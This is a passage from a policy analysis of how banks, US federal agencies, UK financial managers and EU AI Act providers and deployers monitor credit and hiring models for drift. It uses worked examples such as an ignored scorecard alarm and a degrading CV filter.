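The OCC also treats overrides that consistently improve on a model as a sign that the model needs revision. Suppose loan officers reverse 90 refusals in a year, and the scorecard puts the average risk of these applicants at 12 percent, so about 11 should default. If only 4 do, which would happen by chance about one time in 80, the officers probably know something that the scorecard doesn't use.

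Officers are a less reliable safeguard when a model approves too many people. The guidance warns that people seldom challenge a result that benefits them. In July the lender's scorecard was accepting people it should have refused, and an officer who earns commission on loans would have had little reason to complain.

The board of directors was ultimately responsible, though it could delegate the work to senior managers, who had to report to it regularly on significant model risk. Staff who controlled that risk were to have the authority to restrict a model's use. The OCC said a bank could show that its challengers had influence by pointing to "a pattern of actual instances" in which their work had led to changes. Such a record is better evidence than a job title, because a committee can meet for years without changing anything.

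### What examiners asked to see

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* booklet contained questions for examiners based on the guidance. Examiners sampled model documents and validation reports. For each model, they looked for the performance measures, the thresholds the bank had set and its reasons for choosing them. They also checked whether monitoring reports were on time and reached the right people, and what happened after a model crossed a threshold.

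They also read the minutes of board and committee meetings to see whether directors understood the risks, discussed significant issues and challenged what managers told them. Reports to the board could list models that were underperforming, overdue for validation, or in use without having been validated. A questionnaire at the back had one column for yes or no and another for the document that supported the answer. One question was whether the bank had trained enough people to avoid depending on a single employee for any part of the work.

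The FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (October 2025), an examination module, tells examiners to find out who reviews the monitoring results, whether a model that failed validation is still in use, and whether anyone lowered the severity of a finding so that a model could pass. Examiners may also read the validators' CVs. The FDIC tells them not to criticise a bank with few, simple, low-risk models for skipping some of these steps.

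These questions work well for finding a bank with no monitor, or one where staff ignored an alarm. They are less likely to reveal that a monitor measures the wrong thing, because its paperwork can still be complete. An examiner might read twelve monthly reports, all on time and all showing a PSI of zero, and conclude that the lender's scorecard was fine. The examiner could expose the problem by asking why the lender chose PSI and what it would miss, but only if the examiner knew enough to judge the answer.

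### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13 and withdrew the examiners' booklet and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance is about 12 pages long, down from 21, and mostly describes "sound practice", whereas the old guidance set out what banks "should" do.

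| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Back-testing | Part of regular monitoring | One possible form of outcomes analysis |
| Early warnings when outcomes are slow | Banks should have them | No mention |
| Overrides | Banks should analyse reasons and results | No mention |
| Procedures for responding to problems | Banks should have them | A good plan "may" include them |
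| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible | No mention |
| Power to restrict a model's use | Control staff should have it | Challengers have enough standing and influence to bring about change |

The agencies now describe monitoring as evaluating how closely a model's performance matches expectations, given possible changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, the relevance of data, or market conditions. If the model no longer performs as expected, the bank may adjust the output by hand, correct the model or rebuild it, depending on its policy. How often the bank monitors a model depends on the model's type, the new data available and how important the model is.

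A bank that follows this description could catch the invented lender's problem, because higher rents and energy bills are a change in market conditions. But it could also miss the problem until the following July, because nothing in the new text directs banks to look at early missed payments.

The provision on responsibility is more specific. Under good governance, banks "delineate the individual(s) responsible for key activities", from development through validation to ongoing monitoring. This deals with the confusion when several groups each assume that another is watching. But naming the person who watches a model doesn't give that person the power to suspend it or make them personally liable in the way British managers are.

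Banks remain responsible for models they buy. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may not reveal its code, data or method, but still describe validation, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis as sound practice. In 2011 they had also asked banks to use their own outcomes in these checks, which was useful because a vendor's average across many customers can hide poor performance at one bank. Hospitals found the same problem with Epic's sepsis model. The same agencies and the credit union supervisor sought comments on new guidance about outside suppliers in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

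Two definitions also became narrower. A "model" now has to be complex, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. The lender's scorecard probably still qualifies because it rests on statistics, but the rule that refuses anyone at 10 percent or above does not, even though it decides who gets a loan. "Model risk" used to mean the potential for any adverse consequences and now covers only *financial* ones. A scorecard that wrongly refuses good borrowers costs a bank some profit, but most of the harm falls on the people it refuses. Other laws protect them, including laws against discrimination in lending.

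The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The invented lender would be far below that level if it were a bank, since it would lend $120 million a year if its average loan were $10,000. The guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do unusual business, which might include a small online bank that approves every loan by algorithm.

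### What "no supervisory criticism" means

The introduction to SR 26-2 states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk".

Supervisory criticism includes a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the bank has to correct. An examiner can't issue one merely because the lender has no annual review. But the examiner could write that the lender kept making loans that were defaulting at twice the expected rate, had evidence of this in November, and had no procedure for acting on it. The criticism would rest on the danger to the bank, and the missing procedure would be part of the evidence.

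The legal change is smaller than it looks, because the 2021 regulations cited in the footnote already told examiners not to criticise a bank for failing to follow guidance. But banks had long treated SR 11-7 as close to compulsory. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office had concluded SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets Congress overturn agencies' rules. A bank that wants to spend less on monitoring can now point to a plain statement near the start of the document.

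The footnote's effect also depends on whether supervisors are willing to use it. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the leading Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged the agencies to drop other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism.

### What a bank would still want in its files

The lender still has a good reason to keep records. An examiner investigates an unsafe practice after losses have appeared, when the warning signs seem obvious. A record made at the time shows what the lender knew and when. Without one, the examiner can't easily tell a lender that responded sensibly to an unlucky year from one that never checked.

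For the November alarm, the record might give the actual and expected numbers of missed payments. It would name the analyst who ruled out a fault in the payment system the next day, and the manager who then sent borderline applications to loan officers. In January, someone would add a note explaining why the successful back-test did not justify closing the case.

The lender should also keep a record, written before any alarm, of why it chose its thresholds. Otherwise an examiner may suspect that it picked h = 2 because a lower value would have set off the alarm. A log of code and data changes would let it trace a fault like Equifax's to a date. Records of overrides would show whether officers had been correcting the scorecard for months. A lender that buys its model needs its own comparison of predictions and defaults, because it may lose access to the vendor's figures if the contract ends.

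An ignored alarm looks worse in a bank's files than no alarm at all. Under the 2011 guidance, examiners would check whether a monitor was missing, so a bank had some reason to build one even if it might later embarrass the bank. That pressure is now weaker, and a cynical manager could decide that not measuring early missed payments is safer than measuring them and doing nothing. The footnote discourages this to some extent, because failing to monitor an important model can itself be an unsafe practice. Supervisors could discourage it further by being more lenient with a bank that found and reported its own problem than with one that never looked.

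### Less paperwork and weaker pressure

The argument for the change is that yearly reviews of minor models waste time. Suppose a bank has 200 models, 150 of them minor, and each review takes 40 hours. Reviewing them all every year takes 8,000 hours. Reviewing the minor ones every three years instead saves 4,000 hours a year, enough to investigate the 40 false alarms a day from the previous section, which would take about 3,650 hours a year. For minor models, the agencies now suggest that a bank may only need to identify them, monitor their performance and watch for changes that would make them important.

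This is a sensible use of staff if the bank moves their time to its important models. The guidance does not require it to, and the bank itself decides which models are minor. A model can also become important gradually, for example if a bank first uses a score to choose who receives advertising and later to set interest rates.

The case for dropping early warnings and the analysis of overrides is much weaker. Both use data that a lender already has and give information long before a back-test does. The agencies could have kept a sentence on each and still dropped the yearly review.

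The effect on small banks is harder to judge. They may notice little difference, because the OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance didn't require community banks to validate models every year. Their models also usually affect fewer people. But a small bank has fewer loans to use in detecting a decline in a model's performance, and its PSI can cross the usual limits by chance. Even if it needs fewer inspections, it arguably needs more advice on method than a large bank with its own statisticians.

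State supervisors may provide some of that advice. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that these supervisors oversee about 79 percent of US banks, and that in September 2026 their umbrella organisation published questions, documents and risk levels that examiners may use when they inspect AI.

### Generative AI outside the guidance

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to use their existing risk management and governance to decide what controls these systems need. The guidance still covers other AI, including credit scores built by machine learning.

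If a lender used a language model to read bank statements and passed the results to its scorecard, the guidance would cover only the scorecard. A silent change in the language model could still distort the scores, for example if the model began to misread rent as savings. The lender would have to monitor the extracted figures as inputs to the scorecard, even though no shared guidance covers the language model that produced them.

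The exclusion makes some sense, because methods that suit a fixed formula with a clear outcome are a poor fit for a system that writes different text each time. The article in American Banker argues that rigid use of the old framework was slowing careful deployment, but that removing it without a replacement creates risk, since examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors these systems. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, makes a similar point. Examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine inspections by June 2026, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

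In April 2026 the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It is unclear whether they have issued it. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that in September state attorneys general urged Congress to go further and take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had kept agentic AI outside their guidance that year.

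On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its own examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order uses for what the government used to call artificial intelligence. The framework has sixteen components, including performance monitoring, human oversight and testing. It bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program with permission to make payments could need tighter control than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This seems a better principle than the one in SR 26-2, which excludes fixed rules from its definition of a model however much damage they can do.

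According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring under the framework may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A bank that checked only the average could have missed Anthropic's misrouted requests, described earlier. The framework also distinguishes a person who approves each output before the bank uses it from one who watches the system and steps in when necessary. The second person must actively monitor the system and have the authority and practical ability to intervene, so an analyst with 40 alerts a day and no power to suspend anything wouldn't qualify.

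Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and Morrison Foerster says it sets no new expectations for banks. The framework still gives national banks a good idea of what an examiner might ask.

### Binding rules for federal agencies

The government set firmer rules for its own agencies. On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The rules would normally apply to a model that helps decide who receives a disability benefit, but not to one that summarises meetings.

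As issued, the memorandum requires an agency to test such a system before use and assess its likely impact. The agency must then monitor the system for declining performance and harm to the public, including harm from changes in the system, its data or the setting where staff use it. It must also train the system's operators and provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People harmed by a decision should be able to get a timely human review and appeal where appropriate.

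Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put these practices in place. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it until it does, and must retire it safely if the risks can't be reduced enough. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB.

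Appeals protect individuals, and they can also reveal that a benefits agency wrongly refused someone, which a lender's back-test can't do. Suppose the agency refuses 1,000 people a month, 100 of them appeal, and reviewers usually reverse 10 of those decisions. If reversals rise to 30 with the same number of appeals, the agency has a strong reason to check the model. It still can't assume that the other 900 decisions were right, because people who are ill or don't understand the refusal letter may never appeal. Reviewing a random sample of those cases would help the agency find wrongful refusals that nobody appealed.

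The memorandum is stronger than the bank guidance because it imposes duties and requires agencies to stop using systems that don't comply. Its weak point is enforcement, because an agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact and its own officer grants the waivers, whereas bank examiners don't work for the banks they examine. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within but are legally independent, can check those decisions. For each system on the agency's high-impact list that is in use after the deadline, an inspector general could ask for a recent monitoring result or a signed waiver. If there is a monitoring result, the inspector general could then ask who read it and what that person did.

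## Named managers in British finance

In Britain, a bank has to tell the authorities which senior manager is responsible for each main part of its business. If something goes wrong there and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it, the authorities can fine the manager or ban them from the industry. The American guidance of April 2026 encourages banks to name the people who monitor their models, but doesn't make those people liable if the monitoring fails.

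The Senior Managers Regime began in 2016 in response to the financial crisis, after which very few senior bankers had faced any penalty. It now also covers insurers and most other financial firms. Two authorities enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, deals with the financial safety of banks and insurers, and the FCA deals with how firms treat their customers.

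### What a senior manager answers for

Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities describing the parts of the business they answer for. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that if a manager's company breaks rules in one of those areas, the authorities can act against the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. The authorities can also act against a manager who breaches their code of conduct, which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and within the rules. Where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, senior managers must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

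The part about continuing breaches matters most for monitoring, because a manager who had good reasons to approve a scorecard two years ago may be unable to justify leaving it running after three bad monthly readings.

Under the duty of responsibility, a manager is liable for a model that got worse only if the authority proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that area, and that the manager didn't take reasonable steps. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament removed that part in 2016. In the guidance on its conduct rules, the FCA also looks for "personal culpability", which depends partly on whether the manager acted deliberately and whether their conduct fell below a reasonable standard. Managers still need good records. The authority can read the firm's emails, minutes and system logs, but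 a manager who asked the right question only in conversation will struggle to prove it.

In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system, which locked many customers out of their accounts. The PRA found that the officer had not made sure the bank properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. The case was about ordinary software, but a manager who accepts a vendor's word that its credit score still works takes a similar risk.

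No senior management role exists specifically for AI, and the FCA and PRA have told Parliament they don't think one is needed. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the focus will often be on the chief operations officer, who usually answers for technology, while the chief risk officer answers for risk controls. But the manager in charge of loan applications also answers for the models that decide them, and Addleshaw Goddard thinks that manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming the other two. This seems right, because the head of lending is best placed to stop the lending. However, when three senior managers share responsibility, each could assume another has dealt with an alarm.

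### What SS1/23 expects of banks

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies only to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses. It does not cover insurers, credit unions or British branches of foreign banks.

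For a bank within its scope, the statement applies to far more than the capital models. The PRA extends it to every model that informs a business decision, whatever the technology, including models the bank buys. The statement has five principles:

- Identification: the bank defines what counts as a model, keeps an inventory, and sorts models into tiers by importance and complexity.
- Governance: the board decides how much model risk to accept and appoints a senior manager who is accountable for the whole framework.
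- Development and use: developers test each model under a range of conditions and outline the tests that staff will later use to monitor it.
- Independent validation: people who did not build the model check it before launch and at intervals afterwards.
- Mitigants: the bank has procedures for adjusting or restricting a model that performs badly.

A supervisory statement sets expectations, so departing from it isn't automatically a breach of the law. But the authorities can use it when judging whether a manager's steps were reasonable.

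The accountable senior manager should be the most senior person responsible for the risks from the bank's models, and their Statement of Responsibilities should reflect this. Their duties may include assigning roles, providing enough staff, and acting promptly when model risk exceeds what the board has accepted. Each model also has a documented owner, who is accountable for monitoring it against the board's limits. If nobody acted on an alarm about a scorecard, the owner would have to explain why, and the senior manager would have to explain why the bank's procedures allowed this.

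The inventory should record each model's purpose, how staff actually use it, its known weaknesses, any unfinished repairs and when someone last updated its performance indicators. Sorting by that date would quickly show which monitors have stopped without anyone noticing. The inventory should also record the model's operating boundaries, meaning the range of data from which developers built it. If rents and energy bills rise far above anything in that data, the owner has a reason to check the scorecard before any borrower misses a payment.

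Banks should set thresholds for acceptable performance and monitor important models more often than minor ones. Someone independent should review the monitoring reports. Banks should use their own outcomes to monitor models they have bought. The PRA gives no specific advice on outcomes that take a year to arrive, which is a weakness for lending. But it tells banks to consider restricting a model if tests show that a significant breach "has or is likely to occur", so a bank can act on early missed payments without waiting for defaults.

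A bank can restrict a model by allowing its use only under strict controls or by banning particular uses. It should record the problem, track the repair in the inventory and tell the model's owner, users, validators and senior management. The PRA calls it an exception when a bank keeps using a model that persistently breaches its limits. For important models, the bank needs a formally approved procedure for exceptions, with a maximum tolerance and extra safeguards such as closer review, more frequent monitoring or an alternative model.

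### How banks are doing

Twenty months after SS1/23 took effect, banks were still falling short of it. According to KPMG's (2026) summary of letters the PRA sent that January, the regulator wanted firms to prioritise fixing the shortcomings identified against SS1/23. In its letter to international banks, the PRA added that it would keep engaging with the accountable senior managers to assess and monitor progress.

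Outsiders can't easily judge how serious these shortcomings are. Banks assess themselves against the principles at least once a year and share the results with their boards, but they don't routinely send them to the PRA. A shortcoming could be an inventory with missing entries or a scorecard that nobody has checked for two years.

The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) made two small changes. Banks within the scope of SS1/23 now also use it to assess their stress-test models, which estimate losses in a hypothetical crisis. The second change clarifies that a bank has 12 months to meet SS1/23 after it gets permission to use its own capital models, although the separate rules on capital models apply from the start.

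### From the Treasury Committee to the FCA's paper

Parliament's Treasury Committee pressed for more specific advice. Its *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, criticised the authorities for doing too little. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted them to abandon a "wait and see" approach. It wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year what the consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI, and how well senior managers have to know the AI systems in their area. The law firm HFW points out that the committee can't impose legal obligations.

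A week later the FCA began the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, into the long-term effects of AI on retail financial services. It published the review that summer, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). *Mills Review*, a commentary by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, says the review linked AI to the Consumer Duty. For example, better use of data and more personal service could fill the information gaps that lead people to make poor financial decisions.

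The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October with more practical material on good practice and areas for improvement. The FCA drew its examples from discussions with industry, its own supervisory work and its AI Lab. The lab includes AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox, in which firms try out AI with the FCA's support. Firms volunteer for these schemes, so they may be more careful than average, and the supervisory work is probably a better guide to ordinary firms.

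The law firm Latham & Watkins says in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) that the paper concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working through disruption). *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) carries a media alert that lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring among the findings, and says that governance is lagging behind deployment. Unclear accountability is a common reason why nobody acts on an alarm, so a firm could fix its monitoring gaps and still fail to respond to alarms.

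The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance", according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) in the trade magazine Insurance Post. An insurer that rents a model could reduce this risk by running its own test cases and keeping staff who can process claims if it has to switch the model off.

Lawyers cited in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* warn of FCA action over failings the regulator detected at more than 200 companies. Readers can't work out a failure rate from that number without knowing how many companies the FCA examined. Latham & Watkins also expects more scrutiny and advises firms to have evidence ready that they meet the FCA's expectations.

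### A drift alarm ignored for ten weeks

Suppose a large British bank uses the invented lender's scorecard and has the same bad year. In mid-November its running total of excess missed payments reaches 2.4, above the threshold of 2, and an alert goes to an analyst. The analyst writes "keep an eye on this" and does nothing else. Missed payments stay one point above normal, so the total rises to 3.1 in December and 3.8 in January. The January back-test shows 52 defaults against 50 expected, and the analyst closes the alert. Internal auditors discover the alert in late January, ten weeks after it went off.

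At 1,000 loans a month, the bank has made about 2,300 loans in that time. If the risk has doubled, about 230 of these borrowers will default instead of 115, and the bank should have refused about 1,400 of the 2,300 under its own 10 percent rule. A prompt response wouldn't have prevented all of this, because an investigation might take two weeks and the alarm didn't show how far risk had risen. But the bank would find it hard to justify the other eight weeks of delay.

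The authorities would first have to show that the bank itself broke a rule. The law firm blog Regulation Tomorrow (2025) says that failing to monitor the outputs of AI could breach the FCA's Principles for Businesses, its most general rules. This bank did monitor its scorecard, but the FCA could argue that monitoring isn't effective control if nobody responds to it. The FCA would then look at the head of lending, who answers for the loans, and the PRA might look at the chief risk officer if that person answers for the model framework.

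The bank's records could help or hurt either of them:

| Record | Helps the manager if | Hurts the manager if |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of Responsibilities | Another manager clearly answers for the scorecard | This manager does |
| Escalation procedure | Any alert open for five days should reach the manager, and the analyst bypassed this step | There was no deadline, or the manager ignored a reminder |
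| Earlier alarm records | Staff usually investigated within days | Other alerts also stayed open for weeks |
| Committee minutes | The manager asked about the rise and set a date for an answer | The committee "noted" the December report and moved on |
| Staffing requests | The manager asked for more analysts | The manager turned down the analysts' request for help |
| Planted-fault tests | Staff had recently caught 45 of 50 faults | Staff had missed many faults, and nothing changed |
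| Decision to keep using the scorecard | Someone wrote down the reasons and an end date in November | Someone wrote the reasons after the auditors arrived |

A head of lending who never heard about the alert might still be liable. If the analyst received 40 alerts a day with no deadlines, the manager should have expected some to go unread. The manager has a much better defence if the bank had a sensible procedure, tested it regularly and had no earlier sign that this analyst was closing alerts without investigating.

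Suppose the analyst did tell the head of lending, who decided to wait for the January back-test. That was a deliberate decision, which counts towards personal culpability. It was also a poor one, because that back-test covered loans made before living costs rose. An email from the analyst explaining this would be among the most damaging records in the file.

The manager could have waited more safely by treating continued use of the scorecard as a formal exception under SS1/23. In November they would have written down why they were keeping it, sent borderline applicants to loan officers, and set a date for suspending it if missed payments stayed high. The bank might still have made bad loans during those ten weeks, but the manager could have shown that they took the warning seriously.

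The duty also covers breaches that continue, so the manager's actions after the discovery matter. They could restrict the scorecard that day, offer help to borrowers who are already struggling, and tell the FCA. Changing the analyst's note or adding a backdated explanation would be far worse than leaving the note as it is, however embarrassing.

### Whether "reasonable steps" is clear enough

Before the FCA published its October paper, lawyers were asking it to clarify managers' position. In January, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that legal experts saw gaps in the rules that could leave managers personally exposed for AI failures. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October paper's findings shed little light on what the FCA expects.

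The FCA says its existing rules already cover AI. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the Treasury Committee that it doesn't intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP. The FCA would judge AI by the same standards of conduct and customer outcomes as other technology. In June 2026 it repeated that it planned no AI-specific rules, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. Many firms once agreed, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023), which summarises responses to a consultation with the FCA. Respondents said that firms' existing governance and the senior managers rules were sufficient for AI.

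There is a good case against detailed rules, because a fixed limit on a drift measure would suit some portfolios and be useless for others, as the population stability index shows. Managers might also focus on staying within the limit and stop asking whether customers were being harmed.

But judging managers by outcomes is difficult when the outcomes arrive a year late, and some AI creates problems that earlier cases don't settle. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who approves a tool after good tests, knowing it has limitations nobody can remove. The tool cuts the time customers wait for a decision from a month to two days. For 95 percent of customers the result is the same as before, but the tool fails the other 5 percent badly. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable for approving it, but says the current rules leave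 the matter open.

With 10,000 customers, 500 would be in the group that the tool fails. The decision to launch may well have been reasonable, but keeping the tool unchanged becomes much harder to defend once monitoring shows who those 500 people are. The existing duty to stop breaches from continuing covers that part of the problem, but it doesn't specify how many serious errors are acceptable at launch, or how much the manager needs to understand about a vendor's secret model.

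Rundle's criticism therefore seems partly right. Examples of good practice show managers what careful firms do, but a manager who fears a fine also wants to know the minimum. In the ten-week example, the existing rules are clear enough to establish that the silence was unacceptable, but not whether three weeks would have been. Banks covered by SS1/23 have a detailed description of a working system, while insurers and small lenders outside its scope have less guidance and often fewer lawyers.

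The FCA could help managers without setting numerical limits. It could publish short case studies, like the one about the ignored alarm, stating what the manager knew each week and when waiting became unreasonable. Otherwise managers may have to wait for enforcement decisions about AI to learn how long is too long.

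## The EU AI Act's division of duties between maker and user

The European Union's 2024 AI Act divides monitoring between two organisations, whereas the British rules place responsibility on a manager inside one firm. The provider develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties, and those for hiring software now start on 2 December 2027.

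Suppose a software company launches a filter for job applications in January 2028. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. An employer with 400 staff and 3,000 applications a year buys the filter. The filter scores each application, and recruiters read the top 20 percent, or 600. The employer hires 60 people a year, of whom 48 usually pass probation.

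### What the provider has to do

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the Act's text with the recent changes marked. Under Article 12, the filter must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A useful log for a hiring filter would record each score, whether a recruiter overruled it, and the model version.

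Six months is also short for hiring. If someone applies in January, starts work in March and finishes probation in September, the provider may have deleted the log in July. The Act requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which is a good argument for keeping logs longer. But data protection law limits how long an organisation can keep information about people it rejected.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the filter so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, overrule it and stop it. For a hiring filter, a stop button could send every application to a recruiter. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on automatic advice, though the experiments described earlier suggest that awareness alone won't prevent over-reliance.

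Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the filter's performance "actively and systematically" for as long as the filter is in use. The provider must follow a written plan and check whether the filter still meets the Act's requirements, which include consistent accuracy. If the provider has reason to think it doesn't, they must immediately correct, withdraw or disable the filter and tell their customers.

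Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. For a hiring filter, the most likely incident is unlawful discrimination. The provider must report this to the national authority as soon as it finds that the filter caused or probably caused the discrimination, and no later than 15 days after the provider (or, where applicable, the employer) becomes aware of the incident. If the filter discriminates in several countries, the limit may be two days. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authority before changing the filter in a way that might hide the cause.

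A filter that gets worse for everyone equally probably doesn't count as a serious incident, so no authority would receive a report even if it rejected good candidates almost at random. The provider would still have to correct the filter's poor accuracy, but only if somebody had measured it.

### What the employer has to do

Article 26 gives the employer these main duties:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
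- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough;
- monitor the filter "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider;
- suspend the filter if using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the provider and the authority without undue delay;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

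The employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at the workplace.

The amended Article 4 is weaker than these duties. It requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee any particular level of understanding. The amendment did not change the duty to assign competent overseers to high-risk systems.

An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank CVs may become a provider itself, with all of a provider's duties, because it has turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help by sharing documents and known weaknesses, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A mid-sized employer would be much better off buying a CV filter from a company that accepts the provider's role.

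### How both can comply while the filter gets worse

Suppose that in late 2028 many applicants start using a chatbot that writes applications in the style the filter rewards. The scores then become worse at predicting who would do the job well. Recruiters still read 600 applications, because they always read the top 20 percent. The share of new employees who pass probation falls from 80 to 75 percent, or from 48 to 45 people a year.

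The provider sees scores rising at all its customers, but it doesn't know how the new employees turned out, so it can't tell whether applicants have become better or have only learned to write for the filter. The employer knows who passed probation, but nobody there has the statistical skill to interpret a small change. Even with a healthy filter, 45 or fewer new employees would pass probation in about one year in five. By the formula for labelled audits given earlier, the employer would need seven years of results, covering about 420 new employees, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall.

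Each organisation may also assume that the other is checking, because the Act doesn't specify who calculates whether the filter still picks good candidates. The provider has to analyse relevant data that deployers "may" provide, but the employer only has to inform the provider "where relevant". If the instructions tell the employer to check that the filter is online and report obvious faults, an employer that does only that arguably complies. The provider might send customers a yearly survey that few answer, though this would be a poor reading of "actively and systematically".

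### What data they would have to share

If the provider has 50 customers like this one, together they hire 3,000 people a year, or 420 in about seven weeks. The results would be complete once those 420 had finished probation. A problem at one employer may not show up in the combined figure, but that figure is still far better than none.

| Information | Who has it | Why the other needs it |
|---|---|---|
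| Who got an interview, a job and a permanent contract | Employer | The provider can't measure accuracy without it |
| Overrides and the reasons for them | Employer | They may reveal errors within days |
| Dates and descriptions of changes to the model | Provider | The employer can check whether results changed at the same time |
| Known weaknesses, and figures that should cause concern | Provider | The employer learns what to count |
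| Results at other customers | Provider | The employer can tell whether a problem is local |

The Act requires only some of this exchange. The provider's instructions must give the expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Article 26 does not clearly require the employer to send routine results, and nothing requires the provider to share a comparison with other customers. The employer and provider would have to agree on both in their contract.

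The Act does require a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers, such as a company whose language model the filter uses. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its duties. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. Similar model terms for contracts between providers and deployers would be sensible, since a mid-sized employer has little power to negotiate with a software company.

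Data protection law also limits what they can share. The employer needs a lawful reason to send records about named people, and may send no more than the purpose requires. Consent is a weak basis here, because someone who wants a job can't easily refuse. If the provider uses the records to improve its own product, it probably becomes responsible for that use in its own right.

Sending totals avoids most of these problems. The employer could divide scores into five bands and report how many people in each band got an interview, got a job and passed probation. It should probably do this once a year, because a quarterly report would cover about 15 new employees, or three per band, and the provider might be able to identify them.

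Totals can also reveal discrimination, without waiting for anyone's probation to end. Suppose half of the 3,000 applicants are women, and the filter passes 23 percent of men but 17 percent of women. Six months of applications would be enough to detect the gap about 90 percent of the time, with a 5 percent false alarm rate. The employer would then have to find out whether the gap has a legitimate explanation, such as a difference in qualifications.

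Ethnicity, religion and health are harder to check because EU law gives such data special protection. The new Article 4a lets deployers use them to look for harmful bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. But the employer can't pass the data to other parties or give them access. It could probably do the calculation itself and send the provider anonymous totals, though a small employer may not know how. Article 4a doesn't require deployers to look for bias.

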